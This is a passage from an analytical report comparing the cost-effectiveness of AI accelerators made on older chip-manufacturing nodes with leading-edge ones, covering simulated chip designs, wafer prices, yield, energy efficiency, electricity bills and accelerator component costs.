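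The simulated advantage depends on how poorly the GPU performs. Developers training large language models now use more of their chips' capacity than the 27 percent figure for the A100. *TPU v4* reports that one such model trained at about 60 percent of peak speed on Google's chips. If a developer got 50 percent from an A100, a G7 running at 89 percent would be less than 1.9 times as fast. The simulations cover only a single machine, while a frontier training run must coordinate thousands of chips.

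Some of the G7's specifications look achievable, judging by real chips made at similar nodes. *A 16 nm 1.60TOPS/W High Utilization DNN Accelerator* (2026) describes a working AI chip called Voltra that performs 1.25 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, almost exactly the G7's density in 8-bit arithmetic. Voltra reaches at most 1.6 trillion operations per second per watt, while the G7's 8-bit rating works out to 3.1. If Voltra's operations are also 8-bit, as is common for such chips, the G7's density is realistic but its claimed energy efficiency may be optimistic.

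Sankaralingam also led the development of a real 16nm chip, Mozart, at a startup. According to *The Mozart reuse exposed dataflow processor for AI and beyond* (2022), it ran AI models several times as fast as the best GPUs despite being almost two nodes behind. That result was for inference on four inputs at a time, and GPUs perform worst on such small batches. Training usually uses much larger ones. In the 2021 simulations, the specialised design trained 11.7 times as fast as an A100 on one input at a time, but only 2.3 times as fast when both chips used large batches.

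Specialised chips from well-funded companies have had mixed results in training. In benchmark results that Davies and colleagues collected in 2021, Google's chip trained BERT at 65 percent of the A100's speed, Huawei's at 35 percent and Graphcore's at 25 percent. Google later reported that the TPU v4 was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as the A100. That result is evidence that specialisation helps, but the gain is smaller than the 2.2 times simulated for the G7, and Google used a 7nm process.

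*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, an independent study, found smaller gains still when it searched for the best chip designs that would comply with American export limits. The best designs were 4 percent faster than an existing restricted chip at processing a prompt and 27 percent faster at generating text. The study limited performance and bandwidth rather than the node, so it doesn't directly test what a designer could do at 12nm. But it suggests there may be little left to gain when the starting point is already a good AI chip.

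### Rivals can use the same design

A company with access to 3nm could build Galileo on that node too. The G7's advantage over the A100 comes from its newer design, and it would disappear if both sides used that design. The 3nm version would then be 2.9 times as fast as the 12nm version, according to the published model.

The designers' own work shows how easily the gains from better design carry over to a newer node. The 2021 version of their chip had the same core count and vector width as the G7, but they modelled it at 7nm, where it took up 141 square millimetres instead of 498. In an interview with Architosh (2020), Sankaralingam said that building Mozart at 16nm kept costs down at that stage of the company, and that a 7nm version would follow by the end of 2021.

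Leading companies don't always adopt good designs quickly. Sankaralingam, of Nvidia's research division, argued in 2026 that the whole industry had spent years overlooking a simple improvement to inference. Computation limits how fast a chip reads a prompt, and memory limits how fast it writes the answer, so using a different chip for each step could raise output by 1.8 to 2.5 times. A state with better designers could benefit from such oversights for a while. But Sankaralingam expects AI to take over much of chip design within two years, which would help companies on the newest nodes at least as much.

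Specialisation also uses up transistors. In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) model a slowdown in transistor shrinking over the eight nodes from 3nm onward. In their model, chips would need at least 78 times the area to maintain past rates of improvement with current methods. The G5 ran into the same limit on area at 12nm when it reached the maximum die size.

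Leading-edge chips have meanwhile become faster. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists a 2024 Nvidia system with 72 chips and a total FP16 speed of 180,000 trillion FLOP/s. That is 2,500 trillion per chip, more than four times the G5's peak. These chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. According to the American think tank IFP, Blackwell uses the same 4nm process as the H100's generation, a variant of 5nm. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that part of the gain came from joining two large dies in one package. A 12nm designer could also join dies, but would need about four G5-sized ones, each with 590 trillion FLOP/s, to come close.

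Matching the H100 would still be useful to a state outside an agreement. By IFP's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on chips from the H100's generation.

### Memory and software

Both Galileo designs assume that the manufacturer can buy HBM. Davies and Sankaralingam note that the circuits connecting a processor to HBM exist even at 16nm. This shows that a processor made on an old node can use HBM, but a state would still have to obtain the memory.

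The designs need less memory bandwidth than a GPU. In the 2021 simulations, halving the bandwidth slowed training by only 8 percent, and Davies and colleagues suggested that cheaper kinds of memory could work. Memory capacity is harder to reduce. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, found that a server needs hundreds of gigabytes to run a single large language model, and 200 gigabytes would take up the memory of 13 G7s.

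A new chip also needs software that translates AI programs into instructions it can run. Nvidia has spent more than a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars developing its version. In 2021, Davies and colleagues tried to reduce this work by building their design from parts that existing compilers already support, such as vector units and caches. Programmers would still have to write a library of basic operations by hand.

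*Defying Moore* calls software a significant hurdle but argues that investing in it makes more sense where alternatives are scarce. A commercial customer can avoid the problem by buying from Nvidia, but a state outside an agreement might not be able to. For that state, much of the software would be a one-time expense spread over all its chips, while the cost of the older node would recur with every chip.

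## What wafers and working chips cost at each node

By Khan and Mann's prices, a 5nm wafer costs 4.3 times as much as a 16/12nm wafer. Davies and Sankaralingam's *Defying Moore* puts the ratio at 2.1. A higher ratio favours the older node because its wafers are cheaper by comparison. Khan and Mann considered older chips unaffordable, yet their prices favour those chips more than the prices used by Davies and Sankaralingam, who think good design can close the gap.

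### Jones's critique of the 2020 prices

Khan and Mann calculated each wafer's share of factory costs by assuming that a factory loses 25.29 percent of its remaining value each year. Jones objected that TSMC instead writes off equipment in equal amounts over five years and buildings over ten. A new 5nm line therefore loses a little less than 20 percent of its value in a year, while a line more than five years old has only its building left to write off. By 2020, TSMC had fully written off its 90nm lines.

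For 5nm, this correction lowers the yearly depreciation charge from $4,235 per wafer to at most $3,349. If depreciation is 24.93 percent of the price, as Khan and Mann assumed, the wafer would sell for at most about $13,400, compared with their estimate of $16,988.

The error at old nodes is in the opposite direction. According to Jones, the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half once the equipment is paid off, but foundries pass only part of that saving on to customers. They earn higher margins on old nodes than on new ones, whereas Khan and Mann used the same margin for every node. Jones gave no corrected figures but judged the errors to be less than a factor of ten.

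Both corrections raise the manufacturing penalty for wafer buyers, which the model calculates as the ratio of chips per wafer, 5.9, divided by the ratio of wafer prices. If the 5nm price falls to $13,400 and the 16/12nm price stays the same, the penalty rises from 1.4 to 1.8. At 90nm, the model's figures imply a wafer price of roughly $1,650, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists a rumoured price of $2,000 in 2004. Using that price would raise the 90nm penalty from roughly nine to eleven.

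A state that already runs a paid-off 12nm line avoids the foundry's higher margin, but only while its existing capacity is enough.

### Where the two price ratios come from

The ratio of 2.1 dates back to April 2019, when Zafar's *Apple A13 & Beyond* reported an estimate by International Business Strategies (IBS) that a 5nm wafer would cost $12,500. TSMC had just begun trial production at that node. Combined with the ratios in *Defying Moore*, this price implies about $5,900 for a 12nm wafer and $10,000 for a 7nm one.

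CSET and IBS give similar prices at 7nm, $9,346 and about $10,000. But the IBS figure is about 50 percent higher than CSET's at 12nm and 26 percent lower at 5nm, which fits the pattern of errors that Jones described.

However, later reports come closer to CSET's price for 5nm. The rumoured price at the node's launch was $16,000, and Epoch AI uses $17,500 for 2024 and 2025. These reports may not be fully independent, since the articles that prompted Jones to write in 2020 all quoted CSET.

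Each side's case would be stronger with the other's wafer price ratio. With Davies and Sankaralingam's ratio of 2.1, Khan and Mann's 16/12nm chip would cost 2.8 times as much to manufacture as the 5nm version, up from 1.4. With Khan and Mann's ratio of 4.3, Davies and Sankaralingam's silicon for the same amount of work would cost only 0.6 times as much at 12nm as at 5nm, down from 1.2. Wafer prices therefore can't explain why Khan and Mann find a tenfold penalty while Davies and Sankaralingam find almost none.

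### Wafer prices in 2026

TSMC charges different customers different prices. Tom's Hardware reports that Apple, the largest buyer of TSMC's newest wafers, probably pays less than others. The table compares the available estimates. The first column combines the IBS price with the ratios in *Defying Moore*, the second comes from CSET, the third lists rumoured prices collected by Tom's Hardware, and the last gives the middle of Epoch AI's range.

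| | Made in 2019 | For 2020 | Rumoured, with year | For 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | – | – | $3,000 (2014) | – |
| 16/12nm | $5,900 | $3,984 | – | – |
| 10nm | – | $5,992 | $6,000 (2016) | – |
| 7nm | $10,000 | $9,346 | $10,000 (2018) | – |
| 5nm | $12,500 | $16,988 | $16,000 (2020) | $17,500 |
| 4nm | – | – | – | $18,500 |
| 3nm | $15,500 | – | $18,000–20,000 (2022) | $20,000 |
| 2nm | – | – | $30,000 (2025) | – |

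The 3nm price is the best supported, because TSMC publishes its revenue from each node. Epoch AI divides the 3nm revenue by the price to estimate wafer shipments, then compares the estimate with an outside count. Dividing the 2025 revenue by the outside count instead gives an average price of $20,800 to $22,700, depending on the quarter, so the true price may be slightly above $20,000.

The $30,000 figure for a 2nm wafer matches an IBS estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. Rapidus, a competitor of TSMC, intends to sell 2nm-class wafers for around $20,000 when it launches in 2027, according to *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026). TSMC's price may include a large profit, or Rapidus may be willing to lose money to attract its first customers.

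There is no comparable recent figure for 16/12nm. Based on the rumoured prices at 28nm and 10nm, the nodes on either side, a 16/12nm wafer probably costs between $3,000 and $6,000, so the two older estimates of about $4,000 and $5,900 are still a reasonable range. Using those estimates, a 5nm wafer costs 3.0 to 4.4 times as much as a 12nm wafer, and a 3nm wafer 3.4 to 5.0 times as much.

These ratios are higher than those in *Defying Moore*, so 12nm looks better here. With the article's speed gap of 2.9, silicon for the same work would cost 0.6 to 0.9 times as much at 12nm as at 3nm. With a speed gap of 4.8, near the top of the plausible range, the 12nm silicon would cost 1.0 to 1.4 times as much.

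Wafer prices are now rising at both leading-edge and mature nodes. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) describes a shortage of 3nm capacity. A 15% increase would bring a $20,000 wafer to $23,000. The shortage has spread to mature nodes. In TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026), the Taiwanese economist Liu Pei-chen explains that TSMC has shifted capacity towards its advanced nodes, leaving less for mature ones.

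Estimates of the 2027 price increases have been rising. In July, TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* relayed a report of increases of up to 10 percent. By November, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), foundries were telling chip designers to expect increases of 10 percent to more than 20 percent. If prices for wafers on mature and advanced nodes rise by the same percentage, the ratio between them stays the same. A state that uses its own factories avoids the higher prices, but it can't sell the wafers it uses for AI chips or use them for something else, and it gives up more as prices rise.

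### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Zvi Or-Bach, the head of a chip company, argued in 2014 that transistors had stopped getting cheaper at 28nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Milind Shah of Google later supported the argument with a chart showing that the cost of 100 million transistors had stayed flat or risen since 28nm. If they are right, a state could make the same circuit at 28nm for the same money as at 5nm. Its only disadvantages would be slower chips, higher electricity use and more chips to package.

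Other estimates show a clear fall in cost after 28nm. CSET's estimated price for the same chip is 30 percent lower at 7nm than at 16/12nm, and *Defying Moore* estimates that the cost of a transistor fell by 48 percent between 12nm and 5nm. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says Apple's last big cost reduction came in 2018, with its move from 10nm to 7nm.

Notebookcheck reports that the silicon in Apple's phone chips rose from 7 cents per square millimetre at 28nm to 25 cents at 3nm. Over the same period, according to TechSpot, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 1 billion to 20 billion. If the oldest and newest chips were the same size, the cost per transistor fell by a factor of 5.6.

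That figure depends on the price of the 28nm wafer. Seven cents per square millimetre comes to about $4,900 per wafer, well above the rumoured $3,000. At the lower price, transistors became only 3.4 times cheaper. Die size also adds uncertainty, since Apple's chips ranged from 80 to 125 square millimetres. Even with the lower wafer price and the least favourable die sizes, the cost per transistor would have fallen by about half, so it is hard to believe that transistor costs stopped falling at 28nm.

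There is better evidence that the decline in cost per transistor has slowed since 7nm. SemiAnalysis calculates that N3E, a version of TSMC's 3nm process, fits in about 56 percent more transistors than 5nm at about 35 percent higher cost. That makes each transistor roughly 15 percent cheaper, which the firm calls the weakest improvement from a major process in more than 50 years. One reason is that the cells of SRAM, the memory built into a processor, are the same size on N3E as at 5nm. An AI chip with large caches therefore gains less from the move than one made up mostly of arithmetic circuits.

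Creative Strategies estimates that the cost per transistor has begun to rise. In its model, a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at 5nm and around $11 on A16, TSMC's 1.6nm-class node. The firm is more confident in the direction than in the exact amount. If a 12nm transistor costs 1.9 times as much as a 5nm one, as *Defying Moore* estimates, a billion of them would cost about $10.40, almost the same as on A16. Transistors on the newest nodes would still be faster and more efficient, but they would no longer be cheaper than those a state could make at 12nm.

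### Dies per wafer and yield

A round wafer can't be cut entirely into rectangles. A common approximation divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, then subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge:

dies per wafer = π × (d/2)² / A − π × d / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer diameter and A is the die area. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 815 square millimetres, the first term is 86.7 and the second is 23.3, which leaves about 63 dies. Epoch AI also excludes a 3 mm rim that manufacturers can't use, which would reduce the count to about 60.

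Some of those dies will have defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is now in square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44 percent of 815 square millimetre dies are free of defects, or about 28 of the 63. At 0.2, only 20 percent are, or about 12. A die of 100 square millimetres would suffer far less, with its yield dropping from 90 to 82 percent. Defects tend to cluster in practice, so large dies usually do somewhat better than the formula predicts.

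By these formulas, a 5nm wafer has room for 89 dies the size of Khan and Mann's 610 square millimetre chip. Their figure of 71 working chips per wafer therefore implies a yield of 80 percent, or about 0.04 defects per square centimetre. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield would have been 54 percent. They made the same allowance for waste at the older node, so their estimate doesn't capture any difference in yield between the two.

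### Rescuing faulty dies

AI chips consist largely of identical blocks, and a chip with a few broken blocks can still work. The manufacturer tests each die and permanently switches off the faulty blocks. Nvidia puts 144 processing blocks on an H100 die but needs only 132 for the main version of the chip. Its 12nm V100, released in 2017, used 80 of 84 blocks. Dies with more damage can go into slower products. The H100 in *Defying Moore* has a lower peak speed of 756 trillion FLOP/s, which matches a version that uses 114 blocks.

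Suppose these blocks fill half of an 815 square millimetre die and the other half must have no defects. Chips rarely have enough defects to use up all the spare blocks, so yield depends almost entirely on the half that can't be repaired.

| Defects per cm² | Dies without defects | Usable dies after switching off faulty blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 of 63 (44%) | 42 of 63 (67%) |
| 0.2 | 12 of 63 (20%) | 28 of 63 (44%) |

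Switching off defective blocks raises the number of usable dies by half at the lower defect density and more than doubles it at the higher one. The resulting yields roughly match the 50 to 85 percent that Epoch AI considers typical at advanced nodes.

Switching off faulty cores should suit a design such as Galileo particularly well. The smaller of its two versions has 2,048 cores, so losing one would slow the chip by less than 0.05%, provided the others could send their data around it. A state with a poor yield could recover a lot of its output this way.

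### The silicon cost of a V100 and an H100

Nvidia's V100 and H100 have almost exactly the same die area, about 815 square millimetres, so a wafer fits 63 of either. In FP16, the V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s and the H100 at 989 trillion. The table uses the 2024–25 price for a 4nm wafer, $4,000 to $5,900 for a 12nm wafer, and the yields after switching off faulty blocks.

| | V100 (12nm) | H100 (4nm) |
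|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | $4,000–5,900 | $18,500 |
| Cost per usable die at 0.1 defects per cm² | $95–141 | $441 |
| Cost per trillion FLOP/s at 0.1 defects | $0.76–1.13 | $0.45 |
| Cost per usable die at 0.2 defects per cm² | $143–212 | $663 |
| Cost per trillion FLOP/s at 0.2 defects | $1.15–1.69 | $0.67 |

The H100's peak speed is 7.9 times the V100's, and its wafer costs 3.1 to 4.6 times as much. If both factories have the same defect density, the V100's silicon therefore costs 1.7 to 2.5 times as much per unit of peak speed as the H100's.

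Differences in yield could raise or lower the penalty. A factory with long experience at 12nm might have 0.1 defects per square centimetre while a newer 4nm line has 0.2, which would reduce the penalty to a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. A state still learning to run a 12nm process might instead have 0.2 defects per square centimetre against 0.1 at 4nm, and would then pay 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. The manufacturer's experience can therefore affect the penalty about as much as the uncertainty over wafer prices.

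The comparison also includes five years of progress in chip design. Davies and Sankaralingam's simulated G5, which is slightly larger than the V100 and uses the same node, would reach 590 trillion FLOP/s. At equal defect densities, its silicon would cost 0.4 to 0.6 times as much per unit of peak speed as the H100's. If a real chip reached half the simulated speed, that ratio would be 0.7 to 1.1.

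These wafer costs are small for a state planning a large computing cluster. Matching the peak speed of 100,000 H100s would take about 791,000 V100s. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the V100s would require 19,000 wafers costing $75 million to $111 million, compared with 2,400 wafers costing $44 million for the H100s. The difference is at most $67 million, while 100,000 H100s at $34,000 each would cost $3.4 billion. Everything the extra 691,000 chips need after they leave the wafer would cost more than the extra wafers.

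## What electricity costs over a chip's life

Khan and Mann attributed the high cost of older AI chips to electricity, but the simulated 12nm chips in *Defying Moore* needed less energy for the same work than Nvidia's newer chips. Nvidia has sold AI chips made at 16nm, 12nm, 7nm and 4nm, so comparing their ratings can help separate the energy saved by a newer node from the energy saved by better design.

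### Operations per joule

One watt is one joule per second, so a chip's speed divided by its power gives the number of operations it performs per joule.

| | P100 | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 16nm | 12nm | 7nm | 4nm | 4nm |
| Peak FP16 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 21.2 | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 |
| Rated power (watts) | 300 | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,200 |
| Billion FLOP per joule | 71 | 417 | 780 | 1,413 | 2,083 |
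| Gain over the previous chip | – | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The first two columns use Nvidia's *Tesla P100 datasheet* and *Tesla V100 datasheet*, and the A100's ratings come from slides hosted by the computing society ACM. The H100's power rating comes from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a conference talk by Nvidia's chief scientist. Epoch AI lists the B200 at 1,200 watts, with about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100. The later B300 has the same listed capacity but draws 1,400 watts, so a newer chip isn't always more efficient in FP16.

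The ratios between chips also hold for real training runs if they all fall short of peak speed by similar amounts.

The H100 performs 20 times as many operations per joule as the P100, but the move from 16nm to 4nm explains only part of that gain. The largest single increase, almost sixfold, came between the P100 and the V100, which Nvidia made on nearly the same process.

### What matrix units saved

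TSMC treats 16nm and 12nm as a single generation when comparing its nodes' power use. *Defying Moore* estimates that the same circuit draws 1.29 times as much power at 16nm as at 12nm, so the node can explain only a small part of the sixfold gain. The number format can't explain any of it, since both chips' figures are for FP16.

Nvidia's main change was to add matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. In 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which the V100's matrix units don't handle, the datasheets show the V100 as only about 1.5 times as fast as the P100 at the same 300 watts. That factor includes the effect of the change in node and every other improvement to the ordinary arithmetic circuits. Dividing the overall gain of 5.9 by 1.5 leaves a gain of about 4 from the matrix units.

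Matrix units save so much energy because each instruction does many operations. Before a processor does arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. According to Dally's figures for a 45nm process, this takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two FP16 numbers and adding the result to a third takes only 1.5. A matrix instruction needs the same 30 picojoules of preparation but uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, equivalent to roughly 70 of those multiply-and-add operations. The energy per operation, including preparation, therefore falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 1.9.

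That is a sixteenfold saving in theory. The V100 gained much less because a chip also uses energy to move data, run its memory and keep idle circuits powered.

A state designing a 12nm chip today would include matrix units from the start, so the V100 is a better guide to its electricity use than the P100. However, the new chip can't repeat the V100's efficiency gain over the P100, because preparation now takes only about a fifth of the energy of a matrix instruction, and eliminating it would save no more than that.

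Further savings must come mainly from moving data shorter distances. According to Dally, reading one word takes 640 picojoules from a separate memory chip, 50 from a large memory on the processor and 5 from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits. Galileo saves energy by reusing data inside the chip instead of repeatedly fetching it from outside.

### What the node saved

The V100 and the H100 both have matrix units. At the FP16 speeds in the table, the H100 performs 3.4 times as many operations per joule as the V100.

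*Defying Moore* estimates the node's contribution between 12nm and 5nm at a factor of 2.3, which should also roughly apply to the H100's 4nm process. TSMC's figures show a larger difference, with a chip using 3.2 times as much power at 16/12nm as at 5nm. A chart in its *2020 Annual Report* gives a chip's total power, relative to 55nm, as 0.07 at 16/12nm, 0.034 at 7nm and 0.022 at 5nm.

TSMC's advertised power savings for each step give a similar range. TSMC claims a 55 percent saving for 7nm over 16nm, while AnandTech's *TSMC Details 5 nm Process Tech* lists 60 percent. From 7nm to 5nm, AnandTech's figure from 2018 is 20 percent, and SemiWiki's *TSMC N5 Process Technology* gives about 30 percent at the same speed. Together, these figures imply that power falls by a factor of 2.8 to 3.6 from 16nm to 5nm.

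One customer reported a larger power saving than advertised for the second step, from 7nm to 5nm. Wireless One quotes Kevin O'Buckley of the chip company Marvell as saying that moving existing designs to 5nm cut power by 40 percent at fixed performance. Part of the saving came from running the chips at a lower voltage.

If the node accounts for a factor of 2.3 to 3.2 in the 3.4-fold gain from the V100 to the H100, design and everything else contributed a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5. Most of that gain therefore came from smaller transistors, whereas design produced most of the earlier gain from the P100 to the V100.

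Running FP8 on the H100 and FP16 on the V100 would double the energy gap to a factor of 6.8, but the doubling comes from the number format, not the process node.

Energy efficiency improved about fortyfold from the P100 running FP16 to the H100 running FP8. The process node accounts for a factor of 3 to 5, and chip design and number format together account for the remaining factor of 8 to 13.

The node also plays a small role in Dally's own breakdown, though the breakdown covers speed rather than energy. Between a 28nm chip from 2012 and the H100, Nvidia's chips became about 1,000 times as fast at AI inference. Dally attributes a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2 to skipping zeros and only 2.5 to the manufacturing process. He makes the same argument in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), where the total gain is 5,000 times over 12 years. These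 factors aren't fully independent, because the circuits for complex instructions take up transistors, and a newer node provides more transistors.

The node matters far more for processes older than 16nm. According to TSMC's chart, a chip uses about 14 times as much power at 28nm as at 5nm, 27 times as much at 40nm and 45 times as much at 55nm. This is partly because the energy needed to switch a transistor rises with the square of the voltage, and the chart shows TSMC's standard voltage falling from 1.2 volts at 55nm to 0.8 at 16/12nm. It then fell only to 0.75 volts and was still there at 3nm, according to TSMC's *2022 Annual Report*. A state limited to 28nm therefore needs much more electricity for the same computing than one with 12nm equipment.

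### The bill for a training run

The electricity bill for a chip is

electricity cost = power × hours × cooling overhead × electricity price

The cooling overhead is the electricity a whole building uses divided by the electricity its computers use. Epoch AI cites a 2023 average of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres in the United States, compared with 1.43 for all American data centres. The calculations below use 1.14 and two illustrative electricity prices, 5 cents and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

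At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs 396 trillion FLOP/s, so 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 702,000 chip-hours. Each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts. With cooling added, the total is 560,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $28,000 at the cheap tariff. The table gives the same calculation for all five chips.

| For 10²⁴ FLOP | P100 | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (million kWh) | 11.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
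| Cost at 5 cents | $560,000 | $95,000 | $51,000 | $28,000 | $19,000 |
| Cost at 15 cents | $1,680,000 | $285,000 | $152,000 | $84,000 | $57,000 |

Using V100s instead of H100s for a 10²⁴ FLOP run adds $67,000 to $201,000 to the electricity bill. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run, the difference is $6.7 million to $20 million.

These figures cover only the AI chips. A server also contains ordinary processors, networking equipment and fans, and Dally puts the total power of a server with eight H100s at 11.3 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Counting the whole server therefore doubles the H100's electricity cost. The ratios between chips would stay the same if the rest of the server always drew as much power as its AI chips, but in a server full of slower chips that share might be higher or lower.

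### When electricity overtakes hardware

The next table assumes that each chip runs at its rated power all year. The die costs are the estimates from the previous sections, which assume 0.1 defects per square centimetre for the V100 and H100. The table uses the P100's release price, but for the H100 it uses Epoch AI's estimate of $25,000 per chip sold, which is lower than the $34,000 release price. In each time range, the first figure uses the higher electricity tariff and the second uses the lower one.

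| | P100 | V100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year at 5 cents | $150 | $150 | $350 |
| Electricity per year at 15 cents | $449 | $449 | $1,049 |
| Cost of the die | $56 | $95–141 | $441 |
| Time until electricity exceeds the die cost | 1.5–4.5 months | 3–11 months | 5–15 months |
| Price of the complete accelerator | $5,700 | – | $25,000 |
| Time until electricity exceeds that price | 13–38 years | – | 24–72 years |

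Even at the cheap tariff, an H100's electricity bill exceeds the value of its die within 15 months. But the bill would take at least 24 years to reach the price of the finished product, far longer than anyone is likely to keep it running.

The result is similar for a complete data centre. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus contained 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. Running at full power all year, it would use $131 million of electricity at the lower tariff or $394 million at the higher one. Three years of electricity would make up 5 to 14 percent of the combined cost of hardware and electricity.

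Electricity's share of the cost has probably not changed much as chips have improved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the hardware cost of the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and their power needs by 2.0. Epoch AI finds that the watts drawn per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because efficiency and cost-effectiveness have improved at about the same rate.

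### Why electricity dominates the CSET model

Khan and Mann's 5nm chip costs $426 to produce. If it draws 300 watts, like the P100 they based it on, it would use $450 to $1,350 of electricity over the three-year life that Khan assumes. That is 51 to 76 percent of the combined cost of the chip and its electricity. The same calculation for a $25,000 H100 gives 4 to 11 percent. The difference comes from the price of the hardware, since the $426 excludes memory, the server and Nvidia's profit.

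With such a large share for electricity, the earlier formula for the lifetime penalty could give a factor of ten. TSMC's chart implies an electricity penalty of about 14 at 28nm. If producing the chip also costs twice as much at 28nm, which is a guess, the lifetime penalty is between 8 and 11. At 16/12nm, the model's production penalty of 1.4 and TSMC's electricity penalty of 3.2 give a lifetime penalty of only 2.3 to 2.8.

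With the H100's price and power as the reference, even a 28nm chip's electricity use would add only 0.5 to 1.4 to the lifetime penalty. The V100 uses 3.4 times as much energy per operation as the H100, which would add 0.1 to 0.3. In that case, a state would pay far more for the extra chips than for the extra electricity.

However, a state making its own chips wouldn't pay Nvidia's profit, so Google's costs are probably a closer guide. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v6e, which Google designs for its own use, costs about $4,300 and has 93 percent of an H100's capacity. It draws 380 watts, so three years of electricity would cost $570 to $1,700, or 12 to 28 percent of the combined cost of the chip and its electricity. If the v6e were the reference chip, a 3.4-fold energy gap would add 0.3 to 0.7 to the lifetime penalty.

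Electricity therefore makes up a larger share of a chip's lifetime cost for a state than it would at Nvidia's prices, but a much smaller share than in Khan and Mann's model. It could be the main cost only if the state could produce the whole accelerator, including its memory, for little more than the cost of the silicon.

### Trading chips for energy

An owner can spend less on electricity by running the chips more slowly. A transistor needs a higher voltage to switch faster, and the energy it uses per switch rises with the square of that voltage. Lowering the clock speed allows a lower voltage, so each operation uses less energy, but the owner needs more chips to finish the same work in the same time.

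Dally describes a small 5nm test chip that ran at speeds from 152 MHz at 0.46 volts to 1,760 MHz at 1.05 volts. The slowest setting should use about a fifth of the switching energy per operation that the fastest does, but matching the fastest setting's output would take almost 12 times as many chips. The real energy saving would be smaller, because transistors also leak current when they aren't switching.

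Nvidia sells slower versions of its larger chips. The V100 comes in a 300-watt version with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a 250-watt version with a peak of 112 trillion. The 250-watt version is 10 percent slower but uses 7 percent less energy per operation.

The H100's two versions differ more. The 700-watt version peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the 350-watt version listed in *Defying Moore* peaks at 756 trillion. By those ratings, the slower version uses 35 percent less energy per operation. This difference may overstate the benefit of a slower clock, because the slower version has fewer active blocks and may not hold its peak speed within 350 watts.

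The energy gap between nodes also depends on which versions are compared. It is a factor of 3.4 between the faster V100 and the faster H100, and 4.8 between the slower ones. Nvidia has used part of the newer node's efficiency to run the H100 harder, so the 3.4 figure may understate the savings the node makes possible.

At current prices, running chips slowly is a poor way to save money. Replacing one 700-watt H100 would take 1.31 of the 350-watt version, which adds about $7,700 in hardware at $25,000 each. Over three years, this would save only $360 to $1,090 in electricity. The slower chip would be cheaper overall only if a finished accelerator cost less than about $1,200 at the lower electricity rate or $3,500 at the higher one.

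Khan and Mann's $426 chip is well below both limits. If accelerators cost that little, their owners could buy more of them and run them at lower clock speeds, so the electricity bill would grow more slowly than in the model.

A state with 12nm chips couldn't close the whole energy gap by lowering their voltage. Going from TSMC's usual 0.8 volts to the test chip's 0.46 would cut switching energy by a factor of 3.0, slightly less than the 3.4-fold gap between the V100 and the H100. The chips would also run at a small fraction of their normal speed, and a 12nm circuit might not work at that voltage. The owner of the H100s could slow them down to save energy too.

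Davies and Sankaralingam instead chose a faster clock for their 12nm designs, 2.4 GHz compared with 1.4 GHz for Nvidia's chips, to get more work out of each die. Energy per operation varied by up to a factor of six across the designs they considered, which had clock speeds from 1 to 3 GHz and different numbers and widths of cores. A state that could make only a limited number of chips would have the same reason to choose a fast clock and accept a higher electricity bill.

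## Memory, packaging, servers and design costs

The logic die accounts for only about an eighth of the cost of making an AI chip. Using an older node changes the cost of each die, but it affects the other costs, from memory to buildings, mainly by changing how many chips the owner needs.

### What an accelerator costs to make

Nvidia's B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, with HBM beside them. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the first four costs in the table, and the last is the remainder.

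| Component of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM (192 gigabytes) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* reports a range of $5,700 to $7,300 for Epoch AI's B200 total. Much of the uncertainty comes from packaging. If a package fails its test, the manufacturer can't recover the dies or the memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes that 65 to 95 percent of packages pass, which means a loss of $420 to $1,700 per working B200.

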